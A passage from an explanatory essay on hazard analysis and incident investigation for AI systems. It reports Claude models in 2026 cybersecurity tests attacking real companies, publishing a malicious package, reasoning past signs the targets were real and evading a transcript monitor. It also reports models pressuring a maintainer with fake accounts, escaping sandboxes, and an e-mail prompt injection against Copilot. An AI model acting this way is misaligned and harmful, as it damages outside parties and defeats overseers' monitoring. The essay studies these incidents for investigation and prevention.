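People with a stake in STPA produced much of the evidence for it. Thomas co-wrote the handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the aviation project's two sponsors. The Google engineers who describe its successes also teach it and promote it within the company.

Advocates can still be right, and the people who know a method best are naturally the ones who study it. Unpublished results are a larger problem. A company that spends months on an analysis and learns nothing has little reason to give a talk about it. The aviation experts noted that a company that uses a new method to find a serious weakness also has little reason to tell its regulator, because this could delay approval. The published record could therefore overstate or understate STPA's success.

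An independent trial would not be hard to design. Organisers could choose several products with known but unpublished problems, assign teams at random to STPA, FMEA or an unstructured review, and give each team the same amount of time. They would then count the real problems each team found and the false alarms it raised. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to use STPA where interactions between people and software matter most, and to keep FMEA and fault trees for parts that can break.

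### Language models as analysts

Language models can make hazard analysis much faster. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* tested this on an assistant that recommends hiking trails. The researchers used GPT-4o to help list 20 groups of people with an interest in the product, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. The model could work through all the losses in a few minutes for less than $2. The researchers say they would not have thought of some of its ideas, such as the risk of sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas.

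Models are most useful for this kind of broad search, because they don't skip the last hundred entries out of boredom, as a person might. But the output needed a lot of work. Human supervision reduced the 1,159 hazards to 50, which means that most of them were near-duplicates. One of the 50, that the system "lacks a centralized dashboard", makes the mistake Leveson and Thomas warn against of naming a solution too early. Another, poor personalisation, is more a disappointment than a danger. The model also proposed 10 to 15 safeguards per hazard, some impractical or too expensive. The researchers pursued only three of the hazards.

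GPT-4o is now old, and newer models would probably produce better lists. Someone would still have to decide which losses matter and whether the control structure matches what people really do. In the school example, somebody would have to tell the model that the counsellor never opens e-mail on Sundays.

Carlucci and colleagues used one model to suggest loss scenarios and another instance to group them. They warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider and doesn't guarantee a complete list. A long, tidy list may also make a team less inclined to look for what is missing. This would be automation bias, one of the hazards the analysis is meant to find. As a simple precaution, the team could write its own list before it sees the model's. It could then compare the lists to see what the team and the model each missed, and over several projects it would learn how much the model adds.

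## How to find which factors caused a harm after it happens

After a harm happens, the people who hire investigators usually want to know which part of the system caused it. That question has no single answer when the harm needed several factors at once.

In the invented product with features A and B, removing A would prevent 85% of the harm among users with both features, and removing B would prevent 90%. The shares add up to 175% because most of these harms need both features, so they count toward both shares. If the company announced that feature A had caused 85% of the harm, the statement would be true in one sense, but many readers would conclude that B was nearly harmless.

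### The but-for test and where it fails

Courts usually begin with the but-for test, which counts a factor as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well when every factor was necessary for the harm. For example, the teenager's forbidden call would have failed without call forwarding, and also if call screening had checked the final destination, so the test correctly identifies both the forwarding and the missing check as causes.

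The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. On the weekend of the harm at the school, the alert software did not flag the pupil's rising distress and nobody was on duty, so fixing only one of these faults would have changed nothing. The test therefore counts neither fault as a cause, and the company and the school can each truthfully say that their own fault made no difference.

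Legal scholars have a better test for such cases, called NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set). A factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without that factor. The alert rule and the counsellor's absence are both causes under this test. The test is close to Rothman's pies, since the investigator asks whether the factor was a slice of a complete pie.

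Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, put a number on this for teams of AI agents and robots. Their method looks for the smallest set of factors that would have had to be different to prevent the outcome. Each factor in the set then gets a degree of responsibility:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of factors in the set, and |W| is the number of other facts that the investigator must hold at their actual values for the comparison to work. In the school case, both faults would have had to change, so each scores 1/2. In the telephone case, changing either feature would have been enough, so each scores 1. The scores are not shares of blame, which would add up to 1, because the two telephone scores add up to 2.

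The formula has the odd effect of making a careless company look better when more of its partners were careless too. If five organisations had each made a mistake that was enough on its own to leave the pupil without help, each would score only 1/5.

Du and Chen ask four separate questions, taken from the law of negligence, to avoid treating the score as a verdict. What duties did each party have? Which did it break? Did the breach affect the outcome? How much harm did the outcome do? A party can break a duty without affecting the outcome, or be a cause of the outcome without breaking any duty. For example, a malicious agent could follow the rule "do damage only if my colleague sends the daily report". The report would then be a but-for cause of the damage, but it would be absurd to blame the colleague.

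Language models do poorly when asked to read the logs and identify what caused a harm. Du and Chen cite a benchmark in which the best methods of this kind identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time.

### Anthropic's four incidents

In 2026 Anthropic found that several of its Claude models had entered real companies' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model tries to find a secret on a fictional company's network. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

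Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described a search of 141,006 test runs, which found that six had reached the systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it before the repository removed it, less than an hour later.

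Several conditions had to coincide. The internet connection was open, and the prompts did not limit where the models could search. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic gives its customers, because the tests were meant to measure their full abilities. Anthropic mostly checked only a sample of transcripts from such tests, after the runs finished.

In two of the incidents, the exercise had also become impossible to complete. In one, the target computer shut down automatically after 24 hours. In the other, the fourth incident, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept the exercise running.

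In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a test.) It reasoned that the models had attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of a simulation. By September Anthropic still thought that a sealed environment would have prevented the incidents, but it now also blamed the models for biased reasoning, which meant interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and for recklessness in pursuit of the task.

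The company conceded that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. An investigator who interviews a human operator has the same problem, because the operator's account may not match what they believed. But an investigator can put a model back in the same position many times with one detail changed, which isn't possible with a person.

### Replaying the record with one thing changed

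Anthropic edited the transcript of Mythos 5's run at a point shortly before an important decision, then let the model continue from there. This is the same kind of counterfactual test that distinguishes interactions from chains, applied to a single event.

| Change to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did next |
|---|---|
| Added technical signs that the system was real | Continued about as often as before |
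| Added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | Never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays |
| Added a reminder of the exercise's limits, immediately before the decision | Stopped in 90% of replays |
| Added the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of replays |
| Added no reminder | Never stopped |

The first row is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. At one decision point, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of replays without the added signs and 88% with them. Yet it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. If the model had acted because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed its behaviour more.

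Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the surrounding story. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly made that judgment for only 1% of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair, because the copies had to say whether the evidence was real, while the original model could ignore the question and did so for 27% of its actions. But for 72% of its actions, its reasoning treated the evidence as part of the simulation.

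The reminders suggest that the model's recent activity can outweigh an instruction, which matters because the repair relies on instructions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) tells testers to state the limits of an exercise in every prompt, and to phrase them as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). This is a good rule because an instruction still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network, while a claim becomes false. But Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its run, and a reminder had much less effect after three turns. An opening instruction might weaken in the same way, or it might prevent the model from starting on the wrong course at all. The replays can't show which, because they began after the model had already left its intended environment.

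The same edits had different effects on the other models. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Adding a registration record showing that the company's web domain was several years old barely changed how often the model acted against the target, which went from 69% of replays to 67%. When Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to 23%, and in most of those remaining cases the model only read information and changed nothing. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 had lacked a clear statement about permission, so making the exercise look more real would not have fixed the problem.

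In July, Anthropic took some encouragement from the third model, an internal research model, because it had stopped when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original run had made it look much safer than it was. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances were not independent, it might have carried on indefinitely.

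Allowing this model to end a broken exercise without penalty was more effective. With that instruction, it ended the exercise in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The impossible task and the lack of a penalty-free way to stop had therefore helped cause the incident, along with the open connection.

These tests have limits, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. The edited evidence and simulated responses can't perfectly reproduce the original environment. Each replay keeps the earlier part of the transcript, so a model may misbehave partly because it has already misbehaved there. Other AI models graded most of the results, and Anthropic could not check every grade by hand. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates. Its tools for reading the models' internal activity gave only weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write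 down.

### Changing the model instead

An investigator can also keep the situation fixed and change the model. In simulated exercises that could only be solved by exceeding the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. The exact figures are uncertain because another AI was trying to provoke bad behaviour and some models correctly concluded that they were in a simulation. Still, differences this large show that the choice of model mattered.

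A separate incident supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models in its own hacking tests had acted against real people outside the exercise. According to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code, although no real-world harm resulted. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. That share depends on how many runs each model had, so it doesn't show how often Mythos 5 took such actions. The institute had given the models internet access on purpose, so a mistakenly open connection can't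 explain what they did.

Anthropic then looked for causes in the training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on early versions of tasks designed to teach the model limits. Some of these tasks, for example, were impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The version trained without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

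Anthropic later resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a wider set of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, biased reasoning averaged about 2.8 in this version and 4.1 in the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour, but it has not found a single root cause.

### Is the model at fault, or the system?

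Leveson and Kroll and their colleagues argue that safety is a property of a whole system, not of any one component. AISI applies a similar principle to its tests, writing that the test environment must stop a model from doing harm even if the model misbehaves. Conversely, Anthropic writes in its September assessment that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail."

The case for starting with the environment is strong, because closing one connection would have prevented all four incidents, whatever was wrong with each model. Checking a network is also easier than proving that a model will behave well in every situation. Even Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions in nearly a third of the simulated runs.

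But many AI agents need internet access to do their work, so closing the connection is often not an option. A capable model may also defeat the barrier. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed that its models had used an unknown software flaw to escape from a sealed test environment. And in simulations of ordinary programming work, Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundary of its environment in 59% of runs. (For Mythos 5.1 the figure was zero.)

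Some invented numbers show how the two kinds of repair affect each other. Suppose a connection is left open by mistake in 100 of 10,000 test runs, and the model does harm in 80 of those. A better model that does harm in only 30% of them would reduce the total to 30. Closing 90% of the open connections instead would reduce it to 8, and making both repairs would reduce it to 3. The better model prevents 50 harmful runs if the connections stay open but only 5 if most have already been closed, so the benefit credited to it depends on which repair the company counts first.

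This arithmetic assumes that the layers fail independently, but one of Anthropic's results shows that the same bias that led Mythos 5 to continue would also have disabled a safeguard. The company tested whether an AI monitor that reviews transcripts after a run would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

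Hiding the reasoning from the monitor isn't a complete solution either. A monitor that couldn't see the reasoning would probably have missed the internal research model's incident if that model had not written down that it had harmed a real company.

The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. Blaming the system is a mistake if it means treating the model as a fixed part that only needs stronger containment. Anthropic's staff chose the training tasks and the version to release, so the model's behaviour resulted partly from the organisation's decisions. An investigator should trace the model's faults to those decisions, as the NTSB traced the Uber operator's distraction to the company that had left her alone in the car.

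### Does "emergent" mean that nobody is to blame?

Someone can be responsible for a harm even if it emerged from a combination that nobody designed. The call-screening loophole emerged from two features together, but an engineer whose job was to compare them could still have been careless in not doing so. A company that denies responsibility because nobody designed the combination confuses how the harm arose with what people owed to those it affected.

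The argument is stronger if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the combination, which is partly true in Anthropic's case. Before the incidents, the company had never tested a model in an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its limits. But it had already described both biased reasoning and recklessness in documents about earlier models. It also knew that a hacking test should be cut off from the internet, which is why the prompts said that it was. Checking the connection didn't require foreseeing how the harm would happen.

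When a harm emerges from interacting factors, people can be excused for failing to predict the exact sequence, but not for failing to maintain a barrier against that kind of harm. Reviewers should still judge them by what they knew at the time, because almost any combination of factors looks obvious in hindsight.

Dividing responsibility between companies is a separate difficulty. Anthropic and Irregular could each have blamed the other, since both could have checked the connection. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This is sensible, because neither company has to wait for the other to admit fault before fixing things. It doesn't settle what each company owes the organisations whose systems the models entered. It also doesn't reduce Irregular's responsibility, because one company accepting responsibility for a joint cause doesn't leave less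 for the other.

### Investigating with CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's method for investigating accidents. It uses the same control structures as STPA, but starts from a loss that has happened. It has five parts:

1. Define the system, the loss and the hazard, and describe the events without saying who was at fault.
2. Draw the control structure that was supposed to prevent the loss.
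3. For each controller, find out what it did or failed to do, and why this seemed right at the time.
4. Look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication, commercial pressure or gradual change.
5. Recommend improvements, and arrange for someone to check that they work.

The third part does the most to keep the investigation from becoming a search for someone to blame. If an operator pressed the wrong button, the investigator keeps asking why until the choice makes sense, perhaps because a display was misleading or a manager had rewarded speed. For Anthropic's most serious incident, this part might begin as follows.

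| Controller | What it was meant to control | What it took to be true | Why this seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff at Anthropic and Irregular | What the model could reach | The exercise had no internet connection | Each company misunderstood what the other had set up |
| Staff responsible for monitoring | Runs that went wrong | Checking a sample afterwards was enough | The exercises contained only fictional companies |
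| Training staff | How the model weighs persistence against caution | The more usable version was about as well behaved | The difference in test scores was within normal variation |
| Mythos 5 | Its own actions | The internet it had found was simulated, according to its written reasoning | The prompt said that there was no internet access |

Some of these entries are inferences from Anthropic's published accounts, and an investigator would have to check them by interviewing staff. The last row also needs care because the replays cast doubt on whether the model's stated belief explains what it did, whereas a pilot's false belief usually explains the pilot's action.

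In the fourth part, the investigator might notice that the models had changed faster than the precautions. A test network of fictional companies seemed low-risk because it held nothing worth protecting. It became dangerous once models were able and willing to act outside it. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, but it later acknowledged that this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies.

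CAST doesn't measure how much each factor contributed, and two investigators may draw different structures. It works best as a source of hypotheses for counterfactual tests. For example, if the investigator suspects that the false statement about internet access misled the model, the testers could rerun the whole exercise with and without that sentence.

### What to record

An investigation like Anthropic's is possible only if somebody has kept the evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, worked out what to keep by first classifying the possible causes. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data or system prompt. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.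 These errors are closest to the harm, but the other two kinds of factor produce them. (The term does not imply that an agent thinks as a human does.)

Mythos 5's run involved factors from all three categories. Its training was a system factor, the open connection and missing limits were contextual factors, and its reading of the evidence was an error of understanding. No category specifically covers management or supervision, so it makes sense to use the framework with CAST.

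| What to keep | What it can help to explain |
|---|---|
| Prompts, and outside information the agent received | Whether the task was unclear or somebody planted instructions |
| The agent's written reasoning, answers and actions | Where it overlooked or misread something |
| System documents and a log of changes | Whether a recent update introduced the fault |
| Tool versions, permissions, errors and state | Whether a tool failed or gave the agent too much access |
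| Exact model version and settings | Whether the behaviour happens again in a replay |

Ezell and colleagues give an example of a fault that is hard to diagnose without such records. In 2025, researchers found that an e-mail with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These faults probably need different fixes, but the public information doesn't show which one occurred.

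Complete records of conversations also endanger privacy. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies store them for a limited period and extend it for serious cases or risky uses. In 2025 Anthropic normally kept users' conversations for 30 days. Its fourth incident happened in January 2026 and came to light in August. If Anthropic had kept test transcripts for only 30 days, the evidence would have been gone months earlier.

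Records help only if investigators can find the relevant ones. Anthropic's first search missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Its second search covered about 481 million transcripts, and an initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review.

Companies in a dispute also need records they can trust. In Du and Chen's system, each agent signs its messages and names the earlier messages it is acting on, and a shared record makes later changes detectable. The method then reruns the events to confirm each suspected cause. It found the correct answer in test cases where the researchers had decided in advance who was responsible. But the exact version works only with software that behaves identically every time, and it can't detect influence outside the recorded messages, such as a glance between two warehouse workers.

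Outside investigators need more than logs to work out what caused a harm. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In September Anthropic announced an agreement to give METR wide access for at least eight weeks. Outside access matters because most of what the public knows about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, although the company's revised verdict was less favourable to itself than its first.

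### Gaps in incident reporting

Investigators can compare cases only if organisations report them in compatible ways. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) reviewed the rules and databases that existed in July 2026 and found that they do not even share a definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the definitions used by the OECD and the EU's AI Act require actual harm.

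Near misses are valuable because they reveal a dangerous combination of conditions before the last one is in place. Other high-risk industries collect reports of them systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for doing this in AI. If a test left an internet connection open and the model happened not to use it, probably no one would report it.

Even serious events can fall outside the rules. California's law covers four kinds of critical safety incident: access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. Anthropic's incidents don't clearly fit any of them, because nobody was hurt and the company found no attempt to hide what the models had done.

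Incident counts also depend on how an organisation groups runs. Anthropic counts four runs by Opus 4.7 as one incident because they reached the same company. Another organisation might have reported four incidents, and comparing the two totals could mislead readers about which organisation was safer.

Sidhu and colleagues consider the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting a particularly important gap. Automated monitoring misses many incidents. In one study of cloud services for generative AI, people reported 38.3% of the incidents. But people also miss incidents. When Anthropic announced the first three incidents, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

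The forms also differ in their questions about causes. The OECD's proposed form distinguishes a direct cause from a contributing factor and lists possibilities such as human error and overreliance on the system. The European Commission's template begins with open questions, including "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the root causes to a final report. A quick first report is reasonable given the EU's deadlines of 2 to 15 days, but asking for "the likely cause" encourages people to name only one. In July 2026 Anthropic would have named an operational failure, and it added the model's behaviour only after about another month of investigation. Asking which conditions had to coincide, and what evidence there is for each, would make it easier to add a second cause without withdrawing the first.
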